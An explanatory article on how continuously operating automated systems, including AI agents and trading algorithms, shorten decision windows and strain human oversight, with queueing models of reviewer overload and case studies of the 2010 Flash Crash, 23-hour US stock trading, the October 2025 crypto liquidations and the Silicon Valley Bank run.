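# How continuously operating AI systems shorten decision time in finance and emergency management, and what that does to human oversight

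## What is a decision window, and what can a person do inside one?

An always-on system is software that monitors events and makes decisions around the clock. Exchanges, banks, emergency services, power plants and delivery firms run such systems. Some only raise an alarm and wait for a person. Others act by themselves, for example by selling shares, sounding a siren or rerouting a lorry. Regulators and companies commonly answer worries about these systems by promising that a person will oversee them. Oversight helps only if that person has time to notice a mistake and stop it, and that time can be roughly estimated.

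The decision window is the time between the first usable sign of an event and the moment after which acting no longer changes the outcome. Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants use nearly the same quantity. The timeline in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* runs from the initiating event until an action stops being beneficial. Subtracting the wait for a cue leaves the time available for diagnosis and execution. Suppose a pump fails at noon, an alarm sounds at 12:02, and the damage becomes irreversible at 12:12. The window is ten minutes. If closing the valve takes three minutes, the operators have seven to work out what is wrong and choose what to do. An earlier alarm would lengthen the window, while a faster valve would leave more of the same window for thinking.

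### What has to fit into the window

Responding to an event means detecting it, interpreting it, deciding what to do, acting, and checking that the decision or the action was right. The 2022 method for estimating human error from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly divides a response into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution, and coordination between teams. The method includes checking only as supervision and peer review within those functions. Checking needs to be a separate step once a machine does most of the work, because it may be the only step left to a person.

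The NRC method also separates being wrong from being late. Its overall probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt),

where Pc is the chance of an error given adequate time, and Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. If Pc were 2% and Pt 10%, operators would fail 11.8% of the time, mostly through lateness, and better training in diagnosis would hardly move the figure. The two terms are less separate than the formula suggests. The NRC lists time pressure among the factors that raise Pc, so a shorter window can do harm twice, although how much hurry by itself damages judgement is a question for laboratory experiments.

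Automation shortens some of these steps more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can perform into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. Sensors shorten detection, and software that sends an order or closes a valve shortens execution. Interpretation gets shorter when a program reduces ten screens of readings to one score. Deciding gets shorter only if the designer lets the system decide, and checking may take longer, since the reviewer has to reconstruct what information the machine had. Suppose a response takes ten minutes, four of which a person spends deciding. If automation cuts the other six minutes to a few seconds, the person's four minutes become almost the whole delay, and the person now looks like the obstacle despite being no slower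 than before. In earthquake warning, where the window lasts seconds, there is no time for a four-minute decision.

A system doesn't need intelligence to act this quickly. Rule-based software follows conditions written by people, and it can be the fastest of all. In an NRC example, a reactor's safety system injects coolant at a pressure of 1,600 pounds per square inch without anyone's approval. A machine-learned model derives its rule from data and typically produces a prediction or a risk score. An AI agent plans and carries out a chain of actions towards a goal set by someone. These differences affect how people can check each system. Engineers can examine a written rule before it takes effect, and a reviewer of a risk score has one output to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's overseer faces a stream of plans, tool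 calls and intermediate results, which the agent produces faster than anyone can meaningfully review.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. A human out of the loop sees the results only afterwards.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by their causal roles. A reviewer in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a reviewer on the loop can intervene in a process that runs anyway. The usual scales of automation place a system that waits for approval right next to one that allows a limited time for a veto, but Baum and Laux are right that the two differ in kind, as the effect of a late review shows. A system that needs approval does nothing, so whatever the action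 would have prevented can happen, whereas a system that only allows a veto goes ahead, even if the action is a mistake. The same delay can leave a town without a warning under the first design and send it a false alarm under the second.

A person's formal position in the loop may also differ from their actual one. Baum and Laux give the example of a car whose driver must confirm lane changes and can override the choice of route, but cannot interrupt the emergency brake. The driver can at most adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop. They also count someone who reads the logs each week as on the loop, because that person can correct later decisions. The classification is reasonable, but the weekly reader cannot change a decision already taken, and so is out of the loop for that decision.

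*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks case-by-case approval as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring preserves speed but relies on vigilance, which fades over time. The same work calls approving every action of an agent on a long task "impossible by construction". That seems too strong, because developers do design agents to stop and ask. Mitchell and colleagues instead describe users who approve one prompt after another until they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving, so the approval step stops very little.

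In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Jón Daníelsson (2025) writes that much of the financial sector still has humans in the loop, where a person makes or approves each decision, but is drifting towards humans on the loop, where a person supervises the system and can step in. He doubts that firms will keep their promises to always have a person in the loop if removing that person would save enough money.

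### Four ways to lose time

People lose time to always-on systems in four separate ways. They often occur together, but a cure for one may do nothing for another.

An organisation's own system may finish acting before a person begins, as with the emergency brake, even though the decision window is as long as before. Whoever installed the system can usually reverse this by adding an approval step or a veto period, but this delays the action.

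Other parties' systems may shorten the window by making the event itself unfold faster, and the people who lose that time cannot restore it by changing their own software. Daníelsson argues that this will happen in financial crises. In a falling market, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so an AI system that decides to sell will sell at once. Crises that used to take days or weeks could then take minutes or hours, leaving the authorities less time to step in. This forecast is based on incentives, not measurements. By the same reasoning, a system that decides to stay and buy would steady the market.

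More cases may reach each reviewer, so that each case keeps its full window but spends part of it waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Caseloads can also surge without AI, since lowering the threshold on a rule-based alarm can multiply the alerts in an afternoon.

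Markets may stop closing. A market that shuts at four o'clock gives its staff the night to clear a backlog or find an error before trading resumes. In a market that never shuts, the backlog remains while trading continues, and trouble may start when few people are at work. The NRC has its analysts record the local time of an incident partly because a Sunday night may mean reduced staffing. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each. If a firm goes from a 40-hour week to continuous operation without hiring, its average staffing per hour falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

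### Whether the reviewer can keep up

The load on reviewers is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Review can keep pace only if

cases per hour × review time per case ≤ reviewer time available per hour.

Naito writes this as V × L ≤ C. According to Naito, if the condition fails for long, some cases go unread or each gets a less careful reading, and either way reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. If the load grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double a fixed capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito presents the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument about growth concerns institutions to which anyone may submit, so a hospital that controls its own caseload may well keep up.

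But meeting the condition is not enough, because it compares averages and cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer who gets ten cases an hour and spends five minutes on each has, on average, ten minutes of the hour to spare. If three cases arrive together, though, the third waits ten minutes before the reviewer opens it. If its window was ten minutes, it has already closed, even if the reviewer was idle for the quarter of an hour before the cases arrived.

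The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, a standard tool of queueing theory. As *The M/M/1 system*, a textbook chapter, sets out, it requires arrivals that are random and independent at a steady average rate, processing times that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), a single server who takes cases in order of arrival, and an arrival rate below the processing rate. Let λ be the arrivals per hour and μ the reviews possible per hour. The chance that the reviewer finishes a case within a time W of its arrival, waiting included, is then

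1 − exp(−(μ − λ)W).

For a given window W, the chance of finishing a case in time depends only on the gap between the rate at which the reviewer can handle cases, μ, and the rate at which they arrive, λ. If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, six arrive each hour, and the window is ten minutes (one sixth of an hour), the exponent is −(12 − 6) × 1/6 = −1, and the chance is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%.

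| Arrivals per hour | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average time from arrival to finished review | Cases finished within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 28% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 15% |

All three rows satisfy the capacity condition. Twelve arrivals an hour would also satisfy it, with no minutes to spare, but the queue would tend to grow without limit. To finish 95% of cases in time with ten arrivals an hour, the reviewer would need to be able to complete about 28 reviews an hour. The reviewer would then be idle for almost two thirds of the day, which a manager looking for savings would quickly notice.

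These percentages assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, which is a harsh assumption because even a reviewer with no queue would overrun the ten minutes in 14% of cases. But if every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait before a review begins, at ten arrivals an hour, would still be 12.5 minutes, down from 25 but longer than the window. Sharing a queue among several reviewers helps more. When reviewers are busy 90% of the time, the average wait drops from nine review times for one person to about one and a half for five people. Other assumptions make the results too optimistic. Alerts bunch together in an emergency, since one shock sets off many of them, and the formula counts time only from when a case reaches the queue and allows none for acting on the result. The percentages therefore show how steeply punctuality falls as spare capacity runs out, but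 do not predict the performance of any particular control room.

### What a long queue does to the check itself

The formula also holds μ constant, as if reviewers read at the same pace whatever is piling up behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, drop that assumption. Their reviewer glances at a draft that an AI system has produced, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and chooses how long to check it. An escaped error costs K. Each hour of checking reduces the remaining risk at a rate κ, and costs θ, because every other case waits in the meantime. The reviewer picks the checking time r that minimises

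θr + Kπ exp(−κr).

The solution is to skip any item whose perceived risk π is below θ/(κK) and to check each item above that threshold for a time of (1/κ) log(κKπ/θ). Congestion raises θ, which raises the threshold and shortens each remaining check. The modellers solve for the value of θ that is consistent with the queue the reviewing creates.

In the worked example, risky drafts become more common while the number of arrivals stays the same, and the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 30% chance of error, which used to get about half an hour of checking, now passes unread. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, the formula cuts the check from about 46 minutes to 13. It also follows from the algebra that every checked draft ends up with a remaining risk equal to the threshold, so the chance that a reviewed draft is wrong rises from about one in nine to about one in three.

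Bartolucci and Vivo chose these parameters for illustration and observed no actual reviewers, and they concede that θ need not always rise with the load. A perfectly rational reviewer would behave this way, so the result does not depend on laziness or bias. It does not require AI either, since Bartolucci and Vivo note that rule-based triage and badly designed checklists can also clog a queue by speeding up the first pass and leaving errors that come back as extra work. Some field evidence is consistent with the model. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application, after which they searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity.

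This makes punctuality a poor measure of oversight. Suppose the reviewer with 11 arrivals an hour starts to spend half as long on each case. Capacity rises from 12 reviews an hour to 24, the share finished within ten minutes rises from 15% to 89%, and a dashboard that counts only completed reviews would show only an improvement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organisations that deploy AI agents to track not only how long requests have been waiting but also how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. It also recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing the less important agents or bringing in more reviewers.

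## How did trading become faster than people can react?

On large electronic exchanges, people decide beforehand what their software may do, and it then trades with other people's software without anyone approving individual trades. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. A market maker stands ready to buy and sell all day and earns the spread, the small gap between its buying and selling prices. High-frequency firms do this with computers that place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2019), compared two successive two-year periods, the second ending in 2018, and found that the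 automated share of trading had fallen in only one product.

Computers could trade without racing each other. They race because of the way an exchange decides whose order goes first.

### Why being first pays

An electronic order book is a list of offers to buy and sell an asset, such as one company's shares. A trader adds to it by sending a limit order, which states whether to buy or sell, how much, and the worst acceptable price. If a new buy order arrives and a waiting sell order has the same price or a lower one, the exchange's matching engine, the program that keeps the list, turns the two into a trade. Otherwise the new order waits. The engine fills waiting orders with the best price first and, when prices are equal, the earliest first. Traders can cancel a waiting order any time before it trades. The matching engine is rule-based software that processes the orders and cancellations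 for each stock one at a time, as they arrive.

Suppose a firm is offering 500 shares at £10.01 when a related futures price jumps, and everyone watching can see that each share is now worth £10.03. The firm tries to cancel its offer while competitors send orders to buy at £10.01. If a competitor's order arrives first, that competitor gains £10 at the firm's expense; otherwise, the firm avoids the loss. Everyone whose message arrives later is told they were too late. Traders call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. It takes no special insight, since all the participants saw the same signal. Even if they had identical equipment, the exchange would still have to process one message first.

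The firm with the outdated offer must decide before the first competing order arrives. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma because each firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing to the others, but none is better off once they have all paid. Firms have bought microwave links between cities, space next to the exchanges' computers, and chips with the trading rules built in. People take part only by choosing the rules and limits beforehand, which Baum and Laux would call the anticipatory way.

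### What the London messages showed

Ordinary market data record only the orders that change the order book, so researchers can't see when a firm raced for a trade and arrived too late. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including failed attempts, which the UK's financial regulator had requested under its legal powers. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants competed for the same share at the same price at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

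Stock in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and for 44% when Aquilina and colleagues allowed a race to last up to three milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

The five to ten microseconds are the winner's lead over the runner-up, not the time either firm took to respond to the signal. A person would be too slow by either measure, since pressing a button at the sight of a light takes roughly a quarter of a second. The leads are so small that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win.

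The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. Together, though, the races cost investors about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on trades made outside them, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid an average spread of just over three basis points, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. An exchange could do this by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together in an auction, so that arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage.

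Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at stake at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks in one country. Their range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion reflects different definitions of a race and does not account for how other markets may differ from London. They conclude that the cost is significant for large investors, but that households need not worry about it when saving for retirement. The gains are concentrated in a few firms. Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87%, because several of them usually competed in the same race.

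The evidence from other markets is less direct. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) reports an average of 68 latency-arbitrage opportunities per stock per day for 120 US stocks between 2010 and 2023, with a maximum of 1,211. These opportunities were inferred from price quotes and are not observed races, so the number does not show that the US has fewer races than London. In Chicago futures data, *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) identifies transactions within a few microseconds of each other. Some may be races, but the exchange's order handling could also bunch transactions together, and the public data omit the failed attempts needed to tell the difference.

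### What investors gain from fast trading

Aquilina and colleagues criticize the race but accept that the move from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, made trading cheaper. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect news, is also faster. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) reports that from 2010 to 2012, when the price of the main S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago moved by a single step, trading in a fund that tracks the same index rose about thirtyfold, starting as soon as news of the move reached the exchanges in New Jersey. An investor who buys the fund a second later therefore pays an up-to-date price without following the futures market.

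More recently, Coughlan and Orlov, economists at the CFTC, studied US futures markets from 2012 to 2021. They concluded that high-frequency firms improve markets more through market making than they harm them through aggressive bets on the direction of prices. Fast firms may prefer markets that already work well, which would make them look beneficial even if they had no effect. To account for this, Coughlan and Orlov used a 2015 change in how the Chicago exchange set daily settlement prices for farm commodities, and their results still held.

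These benefits do not depend on trading a few microseconds faster. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. Since then firms have gone from competing over milliseconds to competing over microseconds, but a long-term investor gains little from a correct price a few microseconds sooner. Averages over ordinary days are also a poor guide to the rare occasions when fast trading goes badly wrong.

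### The Flash Crash, step by step

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No economic news explained either movement. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the main narrative of that account and adds its own analysis of trading in the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract at the centre of the crash. Each contract was then worth about $50,000.

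At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a rule-based program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. At the average volume of the three preceding days, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to complete the order. Instead it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. The fund's staff had ample time before the sale began to add a price limit or a minimum duration.

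High-frequency firms were among the first buyers, along with other investors and arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold the matching shares. The high-frequency firms did not want to keep the contracts and soon began rapidly reselling them to one another. Over the day they bought and sold well over a million contracts, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000. Such reselling adds to trading volume without bringing in anyone willing to hold the contracts, and the fund's program based its pace on volume.

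For the first nine minutes or so, prices fell without collapsing. Someone watching the fund's program was on the loop, with enough time to pause it. But the program was doing what its users had told it to do, unlike the faulty software at the broker Knight Capital two years later, so no fault alarm would have gone off. Heavy volume usually means a large order is easy to sell, so the figures on the screen may even have been reassuring.

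The steep fall began at about 2:41. Sellers kept coming and buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, while the fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. In those four minutes, a trader could have switched off one firm's system, and an investor with cash could have placed a bid. But to buy with any confidence, the investor would have had to rule out terrible news as the cause of the fall, which was hard to do in that time.

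At 2:45:28 Stop Logic, another rule-based system and an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It steps in when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a stated level, would push the price beyond a set range. During the pause traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them until it reopened with an auction. Five seconds was long enough for software to send new bids, and perhaps for a person to act on a decision already made, but too short for anyone to investigate the cause of the fall. Yet when trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised, and shortly afterwards it began to rise.

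Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many came from stop orders placed by small investors, who had decided in advance to sell and had only minutes to change their minds. Human oversight also kept some potential buyers out of the market. CFTC and SEC staff found that many firms had built their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation before resuming. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers when other firms needed them. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but only afterwards.

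### What caused it?

Kirilenko and colleagues examined more than 15,000 trading accounts and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. They measured how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, over the previous three days, and found that the pattern did not change as prices fell in the crash. In an earlier version of the paper, first circulated in 2010 and revised in 2014, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version is more cautious about causes. The unchanged pattern does not rule out that these firms made the crash worse, because trading that does no harm on a calm day can do a lot of harm when buyers are scarce. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped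 further.

In 2015 US authorities named another suspect in the steep fall, the London futures trader Navinder Sarao. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders see supply or demand that does not exist. His rule-based program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer and moved them with the market so that they would rarely trade. The CFTC (2015) alleged in its complaint that the program ran for more than two hours immediately before the fall. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book that day, and the program modified them over 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book and pleaded guilty to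 spoofing and wire fraud.

Sarao's admission leaves open whether the crash would have happened without him. In *The Flash Crash*, a draft written before the guilty plea, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the order book to the millisecond. They found little or no relationship between imbalances deep in the book, where Sarao's orders sat, and the price movements that followed. They considered it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash, and thought the fund's large order in an unsettled market was enough to explain it. The timing gives them some support, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. But Aldrich and colleagues concede they cannot rule out an indirect effect, in which other firms' algorithms reacted to the false orders and slower traders left the market as a result.

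Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down, for which Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers what it calls suggestive evidence. Normally, traders buy a share or contract where it is too cheap and sell it elsewhere, which brings in buyers from the other market. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the same research adds that prices on different exchanges had already drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This is compatible with the official account, since a large order does far more damage if it can reach only the buyers in one market.

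There is even some doubt about whether the five-second pause alone caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The pause may have been necessary but not sufficient, or the labels may have mattered more. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, but it is a reason not to treat one successful pause as proof that five seconds will be enough next time.

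### Selling that triggers more selling

A fall in price can cause sales that push the price down further. Stop orders work this way, and so do lenders' demands that investors who bought with borrowed money repay some of it. Let the initial fall be F, and suppose that each round of sales causes a further fall equal to a fraction g of the one before. The total is then

F + gF + g²F + … = F/(1 − g),

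as long as g is below 1. If F is 1% and g is 0.8, the total fall is 5%, five times the original shock. With g at 0.9 it would be 10%. If g reached 1, the formula would give no end to the fall, and something outside it, such as new buyers or a halt in trading, would have to stop the selling.

| Rounds, counting the initial fall | Total fall | Time at one round an hour | Time at one round a second |
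|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1 hour | 1 second |
| 3 | 2.44% | 3 hours | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 3.36% | 5 hours | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 4.46% | 10 hours | 10 seconds |

In this calculation, faster rounds do not make the fall larger, but they leave less time to interrupt it. If buyers arrive after the third round and reduce g from 0.8 to 0.4, the fall ends at about 2.9% instead of 5%. At one round an hour, those buyers have had three hours to read the news, telephone colleagues and decide that the price is too low. At one round a second, they have had three seconds, so only buyers who had already programmed their bids could take part.

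The fund's program in 2010 contained a similar loop, with volume in place of price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's commentary on the official findings, describes how the program's selling raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands five times, counting the first sale. At 9% of volume, those five trades would prompt the program to sell another 0.45 of a contract, so g would be 0.45, and an initial sale of one contract would grow to about 1.8. If each contract changed hands a little over eleven times, g would reach 1, and the selling would speed up until the order ran out. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a seemingly cautious rule, which targets a small share of market volume, can fail to restrain selling when other traders keep reselling the same contracts.

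The formula treats g as fixed, but in a real market g depends on who is there to buy, so speed has a second effect. When selling is spread over several hours, pension funds and other slow investors can buy some of what is being sold between rounds. When it happens within a few seconds, only those already trading can do so. In the minutes before the pause in 2010, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, while high-frequency traders and ordinary market makers together never held more than about 6,000. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders bought most of the rest, and arbitrageurs who bought the futures sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

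## What changes when markets hardly ever close?

When markets close, slow investors have time to prepare their bids between rounds of selling, and firms can do work that is hard to do while positions keep changing. According to participants in a roundtable summarised by SIFMA (2026), the trade association of US brokers and investment banks, firms use the night to process the day's trades in batches, compare their records with those of the other parties (reconciliation), check their risks, maintain their systems and recover from faults before trading resumes. Boards can also meet, and regulators like to close a failing bank on a Friday evening so that it can reopen under new management on Monday.

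Suppose a faulty program has been buying every share twice, and staff discover this at 10 p.m. when they reconcile the trades. If the market reopens at 4 a.m., they have six hours to fix the program before it can trade again. If the market already reopened at 9 p.m., the program may have been repeating the mistake for an hour.

### The US move to 23 hours

Five US stock exchanges (Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X) planned to start overnight trading at 9 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 December 2026. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its existing hours, according to Mint. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) was published that afternoon, before trading was due to begin. The evidence on night trading so far therefore comes from private venues, which already offered it.

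The exchanges were already open from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, including the sessions before and after regular hours. The new session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., leaving a one-hour break at 8 p.m. Opening hours rise from 80 to 115 a week, so a post that two people could cover by working 40 hours a week each now needs almost three. The closure shrinks from eight hours to one on weeknights, but only from 56 hours to 49 on weekends.

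Clearing hours had to be extended before trading hours could be. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and completes the trade if one of them defaults. In June, DTCC extended the hours of its clearing house for US shares, which now runs without a break from Sunday evening to Friday evening and can guarantee night trades immediately (DTCC, 2026).

SIFMA's participants said that many firms' processes assume a daily pause longer than one hour, and that an hour leaves little time to repair a fault. The exchanges have made an exception for some of the most awkward changes, such as stock splits. In a two-for-one split, the share price halves overnight although no investor has lost anything, and a system that has no record of the split could treat the drop as a crash. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) describes new rules under which a share affected by a split, a merger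 or a similar event stops trading during the evening break and reopens at 8 a.m. These shares still have an overnight pause, and it is now a few hours longer than before.

### Limits on overnight prices

Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and Cboe EDGX will not execute market orders overnight, so investors must use limit orders. A market order is an instruction to trade at whatever price is available, and that price can be very bad when few people are trading.

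The exchanges also proposed temporary, rule-based price bands, which the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved on 5 August. Each evening the listing exchange takes two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. Mint and MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) both give the time as 7:30. The lower limit is 20% below the lower reference price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. For a share that closed at $1 or more, each limit must also be at least $3 away from its reference price.

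| Official close | Evening reference price | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $54 | $40 | $64.80 |
| $10 | $10 | $7 | $13 |
| $2 | $2 | None in practice | $5 |

MarketWatch's summary that a share basically can't move more than 20% overnight is therefore true only for shares with a reference price of $15 or more. A $10 share can fall 30%, and there is no limit on how far a $2 share can fall.

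The bands limit the damage but don't give anyone time to investigate it. In regular hours, a share stuck at its limit for 15 seconds triggers an automatic pause. Overnight, trading continues inside the band with no automatic pause. Staff at the listing exchange may halt the share if they judge it necessary, but it then stays halted for the rest of the session. A halt at 9:30 p.m. would give people more than six hours to work out what had happened, and would prevent anyone who urgently needed to sell from doing so. The SEC reasons that trading should resume when more buyers and sellers are present. The exchanges will collect evidence from the first months and then propose permanent rules.

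The order describes the night as a time of lower liquidity, meaning that investors can buy or sell less at once without moving the price, but it gives no volumes. Mondaq reports SEC staff figures that put overnight trading at about 0.9% of share volume, up 359% in a year. UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6* dates the figure to August. This small market has not yet faced a large forced sale.

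### A sell-off with no closing bell

Cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and on 10 October 2025 they went through such a sale. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no expiry date. A customer who puts up $1,000 of collateral with tenfold leverage holds a $10,000 position, and a 10% fall in the price wipes out the collateral.

The exchange does not wait for that to happen. Its rule-based software compares each customer's remaining collateral with a required minimum, and when the collateral falls too low it takes over the position and sells it. This is called liquidation. If L is the leverage and m the minimum collateral as a share of the position's current value, a customer betting on a rise faces liquidation once the price has fallen by

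1 − (1 − 1/L)/(1 − m).

With m at 1%, that is a fall of about 19% at fivefold leverage, 9% at tenfold and 4% at twentyfold. A traditional broker may phone a customer and allow some time to find more money. Here the customer's time to decide ends when the price reaches the liquidation level, even if they are asleep.

Like stop orders, liquidations can trigger one another. If a position can't be sold for enough to cover its losses, the exchange first draws on an insurance fund. If the fund runs short, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes other customers' winning positions, usually starting with the most profitable and most highly leveraged. This slows the spiral because it sends no new sell orders to the market. But a trader who had offset a bet on one coin rising with a bet on another falling may suddenly be left with only the losing bet.

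The trigger came shortly before 5 p.m. in New York on a Friday, when President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Prices had been falling since an earlier threat that morning, and the steepest part of the drop came within about half an hour of the announcement. Over the day bitcoin fell 14%, from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, roughly $7 billion of them in under an hour, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably higher because exchanges report incompletely. These amounts are the size of the positions, not the money customers lost. At tenfold leverage, the collateral behind $19 billion would be about $1.9 billion.

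It was late on Friday evening in Europe and early on Saturday morning in East Asia. Customers who were awake could add collateral, close part of a position or buy at the low prices if their exchange's app still worked, and some complained that it did not. Those who had chosen low leverage beforehand had the most time to act. Human review came afterwards. Binance, the largest exchange, paid customers about $283 million, mainly because some of the assets they had pledged as collateral had briefly collapsed in price on Binance itself.

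US shares offer a rough comparison. After the morning's threat, the S&P 500 had fallen 2.7% by the 4 p.m. close. Some trading in individual shares went on until 8 p.m., but most shareholders did nothing until Monday. By then Trump had softened his tone, and the index rose about 1.6%. The weekend doesn't explain the whole difference between shares and crypto, because crypto traders used far more leverage. If the news had got worse, shareholders would have faced a larger fall on Monday with no chance to sell on the way down. Still, the weekend allowed the news to change before most of them had to act on it.

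### A bank run that could not wait for the weekend

Customers pulled their deposits from Silicon Valley Bank too quickly for the usual weekend rescue. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision of the bank, published that April, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday. The two amounts together made up more than four fifths of the bank's deposits. By the review's figures, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, so Silicon Valley Bank's outflow on Thursday was more than thirty times Washington Mutual's daily average.

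People, not AI, made these withdrawals. They could bank online, and social media and private messages spread the alarm within hours. Most of the deposits were above the insured limit, and many belonged to technology companies that shared the same investors, so it made sense for each customer to withdraw early.

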